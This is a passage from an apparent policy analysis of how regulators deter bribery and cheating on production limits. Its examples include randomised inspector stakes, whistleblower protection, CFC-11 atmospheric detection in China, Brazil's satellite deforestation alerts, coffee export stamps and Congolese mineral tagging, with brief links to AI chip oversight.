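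These games involve small sums, and the players can't ask others about an inspector, whereas a real producer can learn from a neighbour that the new inspector takes bribes. U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, describes how customs services already use rotation, but a manager who assigns posts can also sell the best ones. Assigning inspectors by lot, as in Gujarat, would prevent that if someone outside the agency ran the draw.

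Frequent moves also waste what inspectors learn about a site. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to understand a client's books. Inspectors at a large data centre would probably need long assignments too, since they have to learn how thousands of chips are connected before they can notice that some are doing undeclared work.

### Keeping inspectors' stakes secret

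A producer who knows how much an inspector stands to lose by taking a bribe can offer just enough to cover the loss. Ortner and Chassang propose that the government vary this amount at random and keep it secret from producers.

In the earlier example, exposure would cost the producer $1 million, the breach would bring in $400,000 and the government catches 10 per cent of false reports. A stake of $4 million for every inspector makes the breach unprofitable. Now suppose the government gives that stake to only 40 per cent of inspectors and gives the others nothing to lose. The producer has two sensible options:

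- He can offer a token bribe. Six inspectors in ten accept, but the other four report him and cost him $1 million, so he loses $400,000 on average.
- He can offer $400,000, which is enough for any inspector.

Either way, he expects to lose everything the breach would bring in. The average stake is $1.6 million instead of $4 million.

Spreading the stakes more finely is even cheaper. Let g be the profit from the breach, with k (the cost of exposure) and q as before. The cheapest way to make every possible bribe unprofitable is to set the share of inspectors with a stake of w or less at

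(k − g)/(k − qw)

In the example, 60 per cent of inspectors again have nothing at stake, but the others have stakes ranging from zero to $4 million. The average cost falls to about $935,000, less than a quarter of the cost of treating everyone alike.

Because the producer doesn't know the smallest bribe the inspector would accept, he will sometimes offer too little and lose a deal that would have suited them both. He can't simply ask, because inspectors with little to lose have an incentive to pretend they have a lot to lose.

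Secretly varying pay could anger inspectors who earn less for the same work. Ortner and Chassang suggest that the government instead closely check some inspectors' reports and mostly ignore others'. Honest inspectors then lose nothing, and no contract shows who is under scrutiny. New York's Operation Ampscam used a similar principle, with police officers posing as electrical inspectors and arresting contractors who tried to bribe them. This made it risky to offer even a small bribe to any inspector.

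### When secrecy backfires

Random stakes can make things worse if inspectors already differ in ways that producers can't see, or if conscience is the main thing keeping inspectors honest. Suppose lying would trouble every inspector as much as losing $700,000. A stake of $3 million adds an average loss of $300,000, so no inspector would lie for less than $1 million. If exposure also costs the producer $1 million, he gains nothing from a bribe, and a breach worth $900,000 would leave him $100,000 worse off.

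With the same budget, the government now gives a randomly chosen half of the inspectors a stake of $6 million and the other half none. The producer can offer slightly more than $700,000. Half the time the inspector accepts and the producer makes almost $200,000. Otherwise the inspector reports him and he loses $100,000. He makes nearly $50,000 on average, so the breach is now profitable.

Ortner and Chassang prove that randomness in inspectors' pay helps when weak scruples are more common than strong ones and hurts when strong scruples are more common. Governments rarely know which are more common, but they can look for clues in the bribes producers offer when all inspectors are paid the same. If those bribes are no more than half of what producers would lose from exposure, some randomness will help.

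A government can also experiment by secretly changing the stakes of a few inspectors, keeping the average the same, and seeing whether they report more breaches than their colleagues. If they do, a small move towards the new mix of stakes should reduce breaches. The experiment avoids the usual problem with official statistics because producers don't yet know about the change and behave as before.

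Jing and Riyanto (2022), in *Certainty and Severity of Punishment in Crime and Corruption Deterrence*, had 198 students in Singapore play a version of this game. The experiment shows what happens when the government raises the chance of detection or the average pay by half. Inspectors' pay was random and secret in every session, so the experiment can't show whether this works better than uniform pay.

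| Starting chance of catching a false report | Bribe-taking at the start | After raising detection by half | After raising average pay by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 23% | 28% |
| 25% | 32% | 32% | 37% |

Both changes worked only when detection was already likely. The rise from 32 to 37 per cent could be chance, but producers in that group also offered larger bribes, much as theory predicts when a raise is too small to make inspectors refuse them. In theory, each of these increases should have ended breaches, but participants still chose to break the rules about half the time in all four cases. A government therefore shouldn't set stakes as low as the formula allows.

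The scheme also relies on the honesty of whoever keeps the list of stakes. If a clerk sold the list, producers could pick out the inspectors with nothing to lose, and a complicit government could give it to producers it favors.

### Paying informants

Inspectors are seldom the only people who know about a breach. Drivers, accountants and technicians may see it too, and the captain of the *Essex* exposed a scheme that the UN's inspectors had missed or hidden. Such witnesses make a false report more likely to be discovered, so a smaller stake is enough to make an inspector refuse bribes.

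Rewards encourage informants to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million, and some proposals would offer similar rewards for reporting chip smuggling. Rewards also make it more expensive to bribe people to keep quiet. If ten technicians know about a breach and each could collect $200,000 for reporting it, a producer would have to pay them about $2 million to stay silent. Large rewards also tempt informants, like inspectors, to make false accusations, so the regulator needs a way to check what informants report.

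Olken's experiment in Indonesia tested the use of unpaid informants. In some villages, the team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials had to account for the road money. In others, it also handed out anonymous comment forms, collected them in sealed boxes and had the results summarised at the meetings. Attendance rose by about 40 per cent, but neither measure significantly reduced the total amount of money missing.

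The invitations did reduce the theft of wages, probably because workers knew what they were owed and wanted it, whereas nobody had a similar personal interest in the gravel. The comment forms reduced theft only where schools distributed them. When village officials handed them out, they gave many to their own supporters.

### Letting bribe-payers go free

The person who pays a bribe is a witness to it but usually can't report it without confessing to a crime. In 2011 Kaushik Basu, then chief economic adviser to India's finance ministry, proposed to change this for *harassment bribes*, which people pay to get something they are already entitled to. Paying such a bribe would be legal. The official would face double the punishment and have to return the money, so the payer would have a reason to report him. Officials who expected to be reported would be less likely to ask for bribes.

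In a laboratory test of the proposal published in 2014, Abbink and three co-authors found that immunity could greatly reduce demands for bribes, but that it worked less well when payers had little to gain from reporting or officials could retaliate. A farmer who needs the same officer's signature next year might stay silent even with immunity.

Production limits create harassment bribes too, for example when an officer won't license a lawful poppy field without a payment. But the bribes that let producers exceed a limit are collusive. A farmer who pays an officer to overlook a second hectare can't report the bribe without revealing the poppies. Immunity for the bribe alone would leave him liable for the extra poppies, and immunity for both would let him break the limit, keep the profit and get his bribe back.

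Leniency towards bribers may even make collusive deals more reliable. Christoph Engel, Sebastian Goerg and Gaoneng Yu ran an experiment in Bonn and Shanghai on bribes for undeserved favours. Officials were more likely to deliver the favour when the briber faced a lighter punishment than the official. A briber with little to fear can threaten to report an official who takes the money and does nothing.

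### Hiding who reported

Regulators often promise informants anonymity, but acting on a report can reveal where it came from. If the regulator inspects sites only after complaints, and only one employee knew about the breach, the producer can identify the informant. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, conclude that a regulator must sometimes inspect sites that nobody has complained about, and may do better by leaving some complaints uninvestigated.

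Suppose, as a simplified example, that a breach earns a producer $500,000 and an inspection would cost him $1 million. A technician knows about the breach and will receive $500,000 if his report leads to an inspection. The producer can threaten to retaliate, but every dollar of harm to the technician also costs the producer a dollar.

If the regulator inspects whenever it gets a report and never otherwise, the producer threatens the technician with slightly more than $500,000 of harm if an inspector turns up. The technician stays silent, so no inspector comes and the producer never has to carry out the threat. Keeping the technician silent therefore costs the producer nothing.

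Now suppose the regulator inspects half of the sites with a report and a quarter of those without one. An inspection may come even if the technician says nothing, and the producer will then punish him. To keep him quiet, the producer has to threaten $1 million of harm. The producer then faces a 25 per cent chance of losing $1 million to the inspection and another $1 million to the retaliation, or $500,000 on average. If the producer makes no threat, the technician reports him, and a 50 per cent chance of inspection also costs him $500,000 on average, so the breach is no longer profitable in either case.

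The drawbacks of this policy are that the regulator inspects a quarter of the compliant sites and ignores half of the complaints. Inspecting only 5 per cent of the sites without complaints would be cheaper, but the producer could then buy silence for about $78,000 on average and would go ahead with the breach.

Until 2004 the Financial Reporting Review Panel, a British accounting regulator, investigated companies only after a complaint, and it received about four complaints a year. It then began to investigate many companies whether or not anyone had complained, and complaints rose to about 50 a year. This may be because a company's auditor is often the person best placed to complain, and the change made it harder for the company to guess that the auditor had done so. Chassang and Padró i Miquel present this only as an anecdote with other possible explanations.

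A lack of complaints could therefore mean that there are no breaches or that everyone is afraid. To tell the difference, a regulator can raise the inspection rates with and without a complaint in the same proportion, for example from 20 and 10 per cent to 40 and 20. An inspection then reveals as much about the informant as before, so threats work equally well. If the share of producers facing complaints changes, at least as large a share of producers must have changed their behaviour. The test also allows for malicious informants, who can use the same protection to accuse honest producers.

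In a complicit state, the police may retaliate against informants, at little cost to the producer. AI whistleblower programmes face the same problem. An international inspectorate could still hide its sources by visiting many sites at random, but only if the host state lets it choose the sites.

### Peru's forest inspectorate

A government can undermine all its inspectors at once by reorganising the agency that employs them. Peru did this to its forest inspectorate, OSINFOR, in December 2018 and reversed the decision four months later under pressure from the United States.

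Loggers in Peru need an approved plan that lists the trees they will cut. Some listed trees that didn't exist and used the paperwork to sell timber from places where logging was illegal. To check a tree, OSINFOR's inspectors go to its recorded location and look for the tree or its stump. Their visits also check the work of the regional officials who approved the plans.

The annex on forests that Peru and the United States added to their trade agreement in 2007 required OSINFOR to be an independent and separate agency. Peru set it up the next year under the prime minister's office, outside the ministries responsible for forests.

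This did not protect OSINFOR's staff. In late 2015 the agency found that most of the timber on a ship bound for the United States was illegal. Loggers protested, and in January 2016 the government dismissed the agency's head, Rolando Navarro.

The December 2018 decree moved OSINFOR into the environment ministry. In January 2019 the US Trade Representative, Robert Lighthizer, requested formal consultations under the agreement's environment chapter, the first time the United States had done so with Peru. In April Peru annulled the decree and returned OSINFOR to the prime minister's office.

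The United States could easily prove the breach without an inspection, because Peru had published the decree and the annex was clear about the agency's status. Peru also had a valuable trading relationship to protect. A host state with less to lose might have kept the decree, and the United States might not have challenged it if its government had been less interested in forests.

Navarro's dismissal was harder to challenge, because governments replace senior officials for many reasons and the annex protected the agency's position but not his. A treaty on AI computing that copied this model would also need to specify who can dismiss the chief inspector and on what grounds.

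## Measuring output without the host's officials

Some breaches leave a trace that crosses the border, so outsiders can measure them without the host state's records or permission. The best example is CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol required every country to stop making it by 2010, and governments had reported almost no production since 2006, but air samples from remote places showed that someone was probably still making thousands of tonnes a year.

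Manufacturers used CFC-11 mainly to blow the bubbles in insulating foam. Much of the gas stays in the foam and leaks out over decades. Scientists call the amount that remains in foam and old equipment the *bank*. They expected emissions to shrink slowly after the ban as the bank ran down.

### A decline that slowed

Chemical reactions high in the atmosphere destroy a little under 2 per cent of the world's CFC-11 each year. Scientists can measure the total by sampling air in remote places, so they can work out how much has been added:

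emissions = amount destroyed − fall in the total

In round numbers, if the atmosphere destroys 100,000 tonnes in a year and the total falls by 45,000, the world must have emitted 55,000. If the total falls by only 30,000, emissions were 70,000.

The concentration of CFC-11 fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but only half as fast by 2015–17. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, calculated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, from about 54,000 to 67,000.

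They also considered innocent explanations. If the winds had carried less CFC-11 up to where it breaks down, the total would have fallen more slowly without any new emissions. Models using real weather suggested that this could explain up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. Old foam could have started leaking faster, perhaps as builders demolished insulated buildings, but the leakage rate would have had to double in 15 years, and emissions in the United States, where much of the old foam is, had fallen. The remaining explanation was unreported new production.

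The samples also indicated roughly where the emissions came from. The gap between concentrations in the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had widened by half, which pointed to a northern source. In autumn air sampled at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall with other industrial gases from eastern Asia, which it had not done before 2013.

### What the foam makers said

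The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group with offices in Washington and London, then looked for the companies using the gas. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) presented evidence from 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces that they used CFC-11. PlasticsToday's *Surge in atmospheric CFC-11 levels points to illegal Chinese use* (2018) reported that EIA's sources had spoken to only 21 firms. One seller estimated that CFC-11 made up 70 per cent of the blowing agent used in China.

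These claims came from salespeople, who have reason to tell a potential customer that everyone buys their product. Laboratory tests later confirmed CFC-11 in foam samples from companies that EIA had investigated.

Several companies said that CFC-11 made better foam and cost about $150 a tonne less than HCFC-141b, the main legal alternative. HCFC-141b also harms the ozone layer, though less, and China was cutting its supply to meet a later deadline under the same treaty, while new building standards raised demand for insulation. The limit on HCFC-141b therefore made it more profitable to break the earlier limit on CFC-11.

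That rent was small for each foam maker. A saving of $150 a tonne on 13,000 tonnes comes to about $2 million a year, spread across about 3,500 small and medium-sized firms. The firms probably used several times more gas than escaped, but even then few could have afforded a large bribe. The illegal chemical plants may have earned more.

### The part played by local officials

One factory representative told the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA) that when the city's environmental bureau planned an inspection, officers from a more local office would phone and tell him to shut the factory, and the workers would hide. Cooling Post's *CFC11 in China a "massive crime"* quotes his account, which does not mention a payment. Another factory kept a stock of the legal chemical "just for show". Producers of CFC-11 itself moved often to avoid inspectors.

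Officials elsewhere seem not to have checked. In The New York Times' *In a high-stakes environmental whodunit, many clues point to China*, a refrigerator maker in Shandong province says that nobody checked which chemicals he used. His town alone had about 1,700 businesses involved in making cooking and refrigeration equipment. A manager at a legitimate chemical company told the newspaper that local governments "turn a blind eye" because there was money to be made.

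But other local officials were trying to stop the trade. Shandong authorities closed 15 illegal makers of CFC-11 and a similar chemical between 2013 and 2015. A plant shut in 2012 had made 1,100 tonnes in 11 months. Provincial environment officials wrote in 2016 and 2017 that illegal production was continuing, and one of them called the volume large. Some Chinese officials therefore knew about the breach at least two years before foreign scientists published their findings.

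An officer who phones a factory to warn it of an inspection is corruptible if he does it for money, but he may also want to protect local jobs or help a relative. None of these accounts gives the price of a warning. Bribery probably played some part, but weak inspection seems to have been enough without it in many places.

### Beijing's response

EIA's report came out just before a treaty meeting in Vienna in July 2018. China's delegates there denounced it as baseless, according to Yang (2024) in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*. They said the authorities had followed up on 19 firms and found no evidence against nine, while nine more were still under investigation and one was awaiting test results.

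The delegates accepted the atmospheric study but suggested that scientists tell the government concerned before publishing. The warning could help a government betrayed by its officials catch offenders before they hid the evidence, but it could also give a complicit government time to hide the evidence itself.

The other governments pursued the matter, unlike the whaling commission's members in the Soviet case. The European Union put the emissions on the agenda. Japan said support for the fund that helps developing countries comply might be hard to maintain, and China had received more from that fund than any other country. By November, China was describing its monitoring system as "extremely weak".

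Meanwhile, the environment ministry had inspected 1,172 companies. According to UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), which China wrote, inspectors tested products from 394 of them and fined six firms a total of 1.4 million yuan, or about $200,000. They also raided two secret CFC-11 factories, one behind a seafood workshop, and a third the next year.

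Inspectors seized about 43 tonnes of CFC-11 in the three raids, while the unexplained emissions amounted to about 36 tonnes a day. A raid catches only what a factory has not yet shipped, but three small plants were still unlikely to be the whole source. Yang takes the plants' small size as a sign that production had not widely resumed. The air measurements fit better with inspectors having missed most of the production or arrived after it had stopped.

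In the summer of 2019 the ministry sent its own officers to join local inspectors in 11 provinces and cities. Initial tests found suspect samples at 37 of 322 companies, or 11 per cent. The year before, inspectors had found CFC-11 in products from ten companies, or 2.5 per cent of those tested. The outside officers may have made it harder for local staff to warn factories. But the ministry had also chosen places where it expected trouble, and its laboratories had yet to confirm the 2019 results.

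The ministry also targeted the main raw material, carbon tetrachloride, which is made at far fewer sites than foam. Sixteen Chinese plants produced it as a by-product. From June 2019 the ministry stationed supervisors at all of them, replacing each team after two weeks, and ordered the plants to install online monitors. Chemical companies offered informants rewards of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan.

### Two stations downwind

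Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan lie close enough to China to pick up individual plumes of pollution. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby and colleagues, 2019) used measurements from both stations to locate the source more precisely. Clean ocean air provides a station's background level, and the reading rises above it when the wind blows from an industrial region. A weather model then traces the air back over the previous days and estimates how much each area would have added to the reading for every tonne it emitted.

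Here is an invented example with two provinces and two days. On Monday, every 1,000 tonnes of yearly emissions from province A would add 2 units to the reading, and every 1,000 from province B would add 1. The station records 8 units above the background. On Tuesday the wind has shifted, so the same emissions would add 1 unit for A and 3 for B, and the station records 9. If a and b are the two provinces' emissions in thousands of tonnes, then

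2a + b = 8 and a + 3b = 9

The only solution is a = 3 and b = 2. Province A emits 3,000 tonnes a year and province B emits 2,000.

Real calculations use thousands of readings and many areas, and the equations never fit exactly because the weather model and the instruments both have errors. Scientists therefore look for the pattern of emissions that best fits all the readings, and compare the results of several models.

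CFC emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, give or take 3,000. The increase came mainly from Shandong, Hebei and the surrounding provinces, according to Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. It accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The rest could have come from other parts of China or from other countries, but no monitoring station was close enough to tell.

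The method shows where the gas escapes, which may be far from where it was made. One foam company told EIA that its CFC-11 came from hidden factories in Inner Mongolia. If the company blew its foam in Shandong, much of the gas would have shown up there. Police could use the station data to narrow their search to a province, but not to a factory.

### The decline

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, found that global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes (±6,000) in a single year. Eastern China accounted for about 60 per cent (±30 percentage points) of the drop from the 2014–17 average. In Hawaii, CFC-11 levels no longer rose and fell with those of other pollutants from Asia.

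| CFC-11 emissions (thousand tonnes a year) | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–12 | 56 | 7 |
| Peak years (world 2014–18, eastern China 2014–17) | 69 | about 15 |
| 2019 | 52 | 5 |

Each world figure could be wrong by about 10,000 tonnes, mostly because nobody knows exactly how fast the atmosphere destroys the gas. An error in that rate would shift every year's figure in the same direction, so scientists are more confident about the changes between years than about the figures themselves.

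The drop came too early for the pandemic to have caused it, and Montzka and colleagues think tougher enforcement in China and elsewhere probably did. Exposure from abroad may be only part of the explanation. In eastern China, emissions of carbon tetrachloride and another gas linked to making CFC-11 started falling one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did, so production had probably begun to decline in 2017 or 2018. China had announced tighter controls on carbon tetrachloride in January 2018, four months before the atmospheric study came out.

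China attacked EIA over the proof but also raided factories. Continued measurement is a better test of whether a government is complicit than its first reaction. A complicit government can stage raids and announce fines, but it can't hide the gas in the air over Korea while the factories keep running. The fall in emissions is the best evidence that Beijing wanted the trade stopped by 2019. It is weaker evidence about earlier years, when the central government may not have known about the trade or may not have cared enough to find out.

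### Gaps in the network

Scientists can reliably locate emissions only where a station lies downwind, ideally within about 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres, according to slides published by UNEP. Most of Asia, Africa and South America had little or no such coverage when the CFC-11 emissions were discovered. If the same factories had been in the middle of a continent, scientists would still have known that somebody was cheating but might never have found out where.

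A similar problem has come up with HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making the coolant HCFC-22. Measured emissions are far higher than countries report. HCFC-22 plants also operate outside eastern China, in India, Russia and other parts of China, but the network has too few stations to measure emissions from any of these places, according to Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels*.

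The treaty's members have been slow to fill the gaps. They asked for a study of the gaps in 2021 and for possible station sites and costs in 2023, according to WMO's *Expanding the Watch*. Yang reports that they approved $400,000 in 2024 to assess the sites. A 2026 presentation to the members, published by UNEP, was still about which sites would be suitable. A producer who wants to avoid detection therefore has good reason to move to a region without stations, in which case monitoring would have displaced the production.

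China said in 2019 that it would start building its own stations in 2021. They would help Beijing check on its provinces, but other countries would again rely on the host's instruments.

### Automatic air monitors in Chinese cities

A central government can use sensors in the same way against its own local officials. Chinese cities used to handle their own air-quality readings, and local leaders' careers depended partly on the results. In the early 2010s Beijing introduced automatic monitors that sent their data directly to the central government.

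*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compares readings from 654 monitoring stations just before and just after each station switched to automatic reporting. The stations switched on different dates. Reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to breathe in, rose by 35 per cent immediately after the switch and stayed higher. Satellite measurements of haze showed no matching jump, so the air itself had not suddenly got worse.

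New instruments might read higher than old ones even if everyone had been honest, but a change of instrument would not easily explain why the jump tended to be larger in poorer cities. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose after the switch, which suggests the earlier figures had misled residents about the risk.

Gujarat had kept its human auditors and given them reasons to tell the truth, whereas Beijing removed the step at which someone could change the reported figure.

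### Satellite alerts in the Amazon

Brazil has used satellites to direct its police since 2004. Its space research institute runs DETER, a system that compares new images of the Amazon with older ones and sends alerts about fresh clearings to the environmental enforcement agency. Officers can then reach a site while the people and machines are still there. Before DETER, they relied heavily on tips and patrols in a forest larger than western Europe.

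It is hard to tell whether such alerts reduce clearing. Officers go where clearing is worst, so a simple comparison would make enforcement look harmful. In *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon*, Assunção, Gandour and Rocha (2023) addressed this problem by using clouds, which blocked the satellite's view. A municipality had fewer alerts in a cloudy year, for reasons unrelated to how much its landowners wanted to clear. The researchers also adjusted for rainfall and temperature, which affect both clouds and farming.

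Officers issued fewer fines where clouds hid more of the land, and people cleared more forest there the following year. Assunção and colleagues conclude that monitoring and enforcement together substantially reduced deforestation, and they found no sign that it had moved to neighbouring municipalities instead. This goes further than the satellite research on Indonesian logging, which measured the damage afterwards but didn't provide alerts that anyone could act on.

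### When outside measurement works

The method requires a trace that the producer can't hide, a sensor that the host can't tamper with, and somebody willing to act on the reading.

CFC-11 is unusually easy to detect because it stays in the air for decades, so even gas from a hidden workshop adds to the total that scientists measure in Hawaii. The limit on new production was also close to zero, so nobody had to separate illegal output from legal output. Even so, Montzka and colleagues could only estimate that unreported production averaged between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018, depending on how much of the gas went into foam and stayed there. That estimate is precise enough to enforce a ban, but it would be of little use for deciding whether a country had kept to a quota of 50,000 tonnes.

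Producers can also make a trace smaller. DETER's early images could not reliably show clearings of less than 25 hectares, and small clearings grew as a share of the total. Afghan farmers similarly moved their poppies into small plots behind walls. Other traces are visible but lack the information a monitor needs. The heat from a data centre, for example, does not show what the chips are computing.

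Sensors are safest from tampering by a host state's officials when they are in another country. Chinese officials had no access to the stations in South Korea, Japan and Hawaii, and two separate networks of stations recorded the same decline. The automatic monitors in Chinese cities were more exposed, because officials who could no longer edit the numbers could still interfere with the air going into the machines. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an got into monitoring stations and stuffed cotton gauze into the air intakes to lower the readings, and a court later jailed them.

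Whether a foreign sensor can measure a state's emissions depends on geography. Eastern China lies upwind of two countries that have good laboratories and no reason to protect it. To measure emissions from the interior of Russia or India, scientists might need a station on the host's own territory, and a complicit state could refuse permission or withdraw it later. Satellites don't need the host's permission, but they can only detect what is visible from space.

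Even a perfect measurement has no effect unless someone acts on it. Scientists published the rise in CFC-11 emissions about five years after it began, partly because they had to rule out a change in the winds. Governments took it up within two months of publication. In Brazil, deforestation alerts continued after Jair Bolsonaro became president in 2019, but he said the figures were false and dismissed the head of the institute that produced them. Fines fell, and the area cleared each year rose from about 7,500 square kilometres in 2018 to 13,000 in 2021. Clearing fell after a new government took office in 2023 and resumed enforcement.

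## Enforcement by buyers and payments to host states

Countries that buy a restricted good can refuse it at their borders, so the limit no longer depends entirely on the host state's police. Coffee importers did this on and off between 1963 and 1989, and their system worked better than most later ones.

### Coffee stamps

Most coffee-producing countries and almost all rich coffee-drinking countries joined the International Coffee Agreement of 1962. It gave each producer a quota, based on its past market share, that limited exports but not harvests. Exporters could profit by exceeding their quotas while others' restraint kept the price up. *International Coffee Agreements and the Elusive Goal of Price Stability* (Foli 1995) notes that people barely cut back when coffee gets more expensive. One estimate puts the short-run elasticity of demand at −0.19, so holding back 5 per cent of supply would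 raise the price by about a quarter.

Each shipment from one member country to another needed a certificate of origin. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Regulation (EEC) No 2436/79* (1979) contains the rules for periods when quotas applied:

1. An agency in the producing country filled in the certificate and stuck on export stamps worth the weight of the coffee. The shipment could exceed that weight by no more than 24 kilograms.
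2. The country's customs service added its own seal when the coffee was about to leave.
3. The agency sent a green copy, with the shipping document, to the International Coffee Organization in London within 21 days.
4. The original went with the coffee, and customs officers in the importing country turned away shipments without one.

The stamps made the certificates much harder to corrupt than ordinary permits. According to the International Coffee Organization's *Glossary of Terms Used*, an agent appointed by the organization's executive director held the stamps and released them on the director's instructions. A bribed official or complicit government in a producing country could sign any number of certificates, but those signed after the stamps ran out were worthless. A bribed official could still sell stamps to the highest-paying exporter, which would change who filled the quota but not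 its size.

The Senate Finance Committee told the US Congress that refusing uncertified coffee would help exporting countries police their own quotas. Importers stopped checking certificates whenever high prices led the members to suspend quotas. Under the Council of the European Communities' *Council Regulation (EEC) No 678/87* (1987), European customs officers did not require certificates during a suspension, and exporters again became responsible for making sure the certificates were used properly.

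### Coffee for non-members

The main way around the quota was legal at first, because exports to countries outside the agreement did not count against it and needed a different certificate, without stamps. Producers with unsold coffee therefore shipped it to non-members, often at a steep discount, even though the 1976 agreement, published in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad (1976), forbade governments to allow non-members better terms than members.

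Suppose coffee sold for $1.20 a pound inside the agreement and 80 cents outside it. Anyone who bought a 132-pound bag at the lower price and smuggled it back into a member country would make about $53. Traders called such coffee "tourist coffee", and getting it past customs took forged or misused papers. Members also capped their imports from non-members, so that countries outside the agreement couldn't take the sales that exporters gave up by keeping to their quotas.

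### Why the buyers took part

Importing governments enforced a scheme that raised coffee prices for their own citizens. Foli explains that the Kennedy administration feared economic failure in Latin America would spread communism. American coffee importers also supported the agreement, because they worried that turmoil in producing countries would interrupt their supplies. The United States bought more than half of the world's coffee imports in 1960, so most exporters needed access to its ports.

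The agreement ended over the division of the quotas. The United States wanted more of Central America's mild coffee and an end to cheap sales outside the agreement, while Brazil would not accept a smaller share. By then the US government was also less worried about communism in Latin America. The members suspended quotas in July 1989, and prices fell by 40 per cent, according to the World Bank's *Set up to fail?*. Prices under the quotas had therefore been about two thirds higher than afterwards, although part of the fall came from producers selling their stockpiles.

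The World Bank's *From cartels to cooperation in agriculture and metals markets* instead blames Viet Nam's rise as an exporter. That seems a poor explanation for 1989, since most of Viet Nam's growth came in the 1990s. But new exporters like Viet Nam would probably have strained any later agreement.

In 1993, 28 producing countries tried again without the buyers and agreed to hold back part of their exports. One market analyst called the agreement "an honesty plan". Prices nevertheless rose from under 70 cents a pound to more than a dollar within eight months. Producers can apparently restrain themselves for a while when prices are very low, but this plan did not last either.

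### Tags on Congolese ore

Buyers of tin, tantalum and tungsten ores set up a paper trail in central Africa, but it has no ceiling like that of the coffee stamps. These ores have helped to pay for decades of war in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 2009 the tin industry's trade association launched ITSCI, a scheme meant to keep out ore from mines that armed groups control or where children work. In effect, buyers ban production at those mines. Congolese officials seal bags from approved mines with numbered tags, and the bags go to exporters and then to smelters abroad.

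Global Witness' *The ITSCI Laundromat* (2022) compared the amount of ore tagged with the amount mined. Around the trading town of Nzibira, officials tagged about 83 tonnes in the first three months of 2021. Government and industry officials estimated that the seven approved mines there had produced only about 16 tonnes. The records attributed almost 23 tonnes to one mine, Chembeke, which Global Witness photographed abandoned and whose output it put at 348 kilograms.

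ITSCI (2022) rejected the allegations, replying that Global Witness had counted seven mines when about 25 supplied Nzibira. It also noted that it had reported 1,325 incidents in 2021, of which 876 concerned tags or implausible quantities. The extra mines could explain much of the gap in the total, but not the 23 tonnes that officials had attributed to Chembeke by name. Both organisations' figures are hard to check because ITSCI treats the output of individual mines as confidential.

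Many of the officials earned $30 to $100 a month, and Global Witness heard that some sold tags or charged for applying them. Senior officials also supported tagging as much ore as possible, whatever its origin, because they expected any ore they rejected to be taken to Rwanda and tagged there. An officer who tagged ore from a militia's mine could therefore be taking a bribe, following his superiors' wishes, or both.

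ITSCI tried to protect its tags by keeping them in boxes with three locks. Two government agencies and the miners' cooperative each held one key. Requiring all three to consent should make a breach harder, but all three wanted more ore to qualify, and an official told Global Witness that nobody from ITSCI was present to check.

The scheme also relied on levies that rose with the amount of ore tagged. ITSCI responds that it runs at cost, but even a non-profit needs income, so the levies gave it a reason to tag more ore. The coffee organisation's agent had no similar reason to release more stamps.

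### Ore that became Rwandan

Buyers' demands helped push Congolese ore into Rwanda. By April 2011 ITSCI covered every legal mine for these ores in Rwanda but only one in the Congolese province of South Kivu. That same month an industry programme began asking smelters to buy from verified sources. Congolese miners without tags could hardly sell abroad, but smugglers could take their ore into Rwanda and get it tagged there. A former manager of the scheme in Rwanda estimated that in its early years only about a tenth of the country's exports of these ores had come from Rwandan mines. ITSCI calls his statements far-fetched.

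The problem grew after April 2024, when the rebel group M23 captured the mines around Rubaya, which supply about 15 per cent of the world's tantalum. UN experts estimated that more than 120 tonnes of coltan, the ore of tantalum, then went to Rwanda each month. Global Witness' *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026) describes the Rwandan state as complicit. According to the report, Rwandan troops support M23, traders pay the Rwandan government $3 a kilo on top of the $4 they pay the rebels, and border officials record the ore as it arrives. One smuggler said he could phone the mining authorities and they would bring as many tags as he needed.

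ITSCI (2026) denies that state agents get unlimited tags, and says it issues tags every two weeks after checking what each mine could plausibly produce. It also argues that Global Witness linked no specific shipment to the conflict and ignored real growth in Rwandan mining. ITSCI had suspended four of the exporters in Global Witness's report, but three of them moved to another tracing programme, Better Mining, which denies tagging ore from the conflict. Like Gujarat's factories, exporters that can choose their auditor can avoid a strict one.

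Testing the ore could settle some of these disputes. Germany developed a test that identifies where ore comes from by its chemical make-up, but Rwanda has repeatedly refused to use it, according to an expert who spoke to Global Witness. Rwanda questions the test's reliability. Buyers could test the ore when it arrives without Rwanda's permission, though they would need reference samples from the mines.

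### What a false certificate is worth

A smuggler with no papers has to hide his goods from everyone who handles them. With a false certificate, he can sell them openly to people who have no idea that anything is wrong. The fake timber permits in Indonesia worked this way, and so can a false declaration about who will use a shipment of AI chips. The most he would pay for the certificate is

price with papers − price without papers

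Suppose tagged ore sells for $50 a kilo and untagged ore for $35. A tag on a 50-kilogram bag is worth $750, or at least seven months' pay to the officials in Global Witness's report. If buyers become stricter and the price of untagged ore drops to $20, the tag is worth $1,500. Stricter buying therefore increases the incentive to bribe whoever issues the tags, unless buyers also check the tags more carefully.

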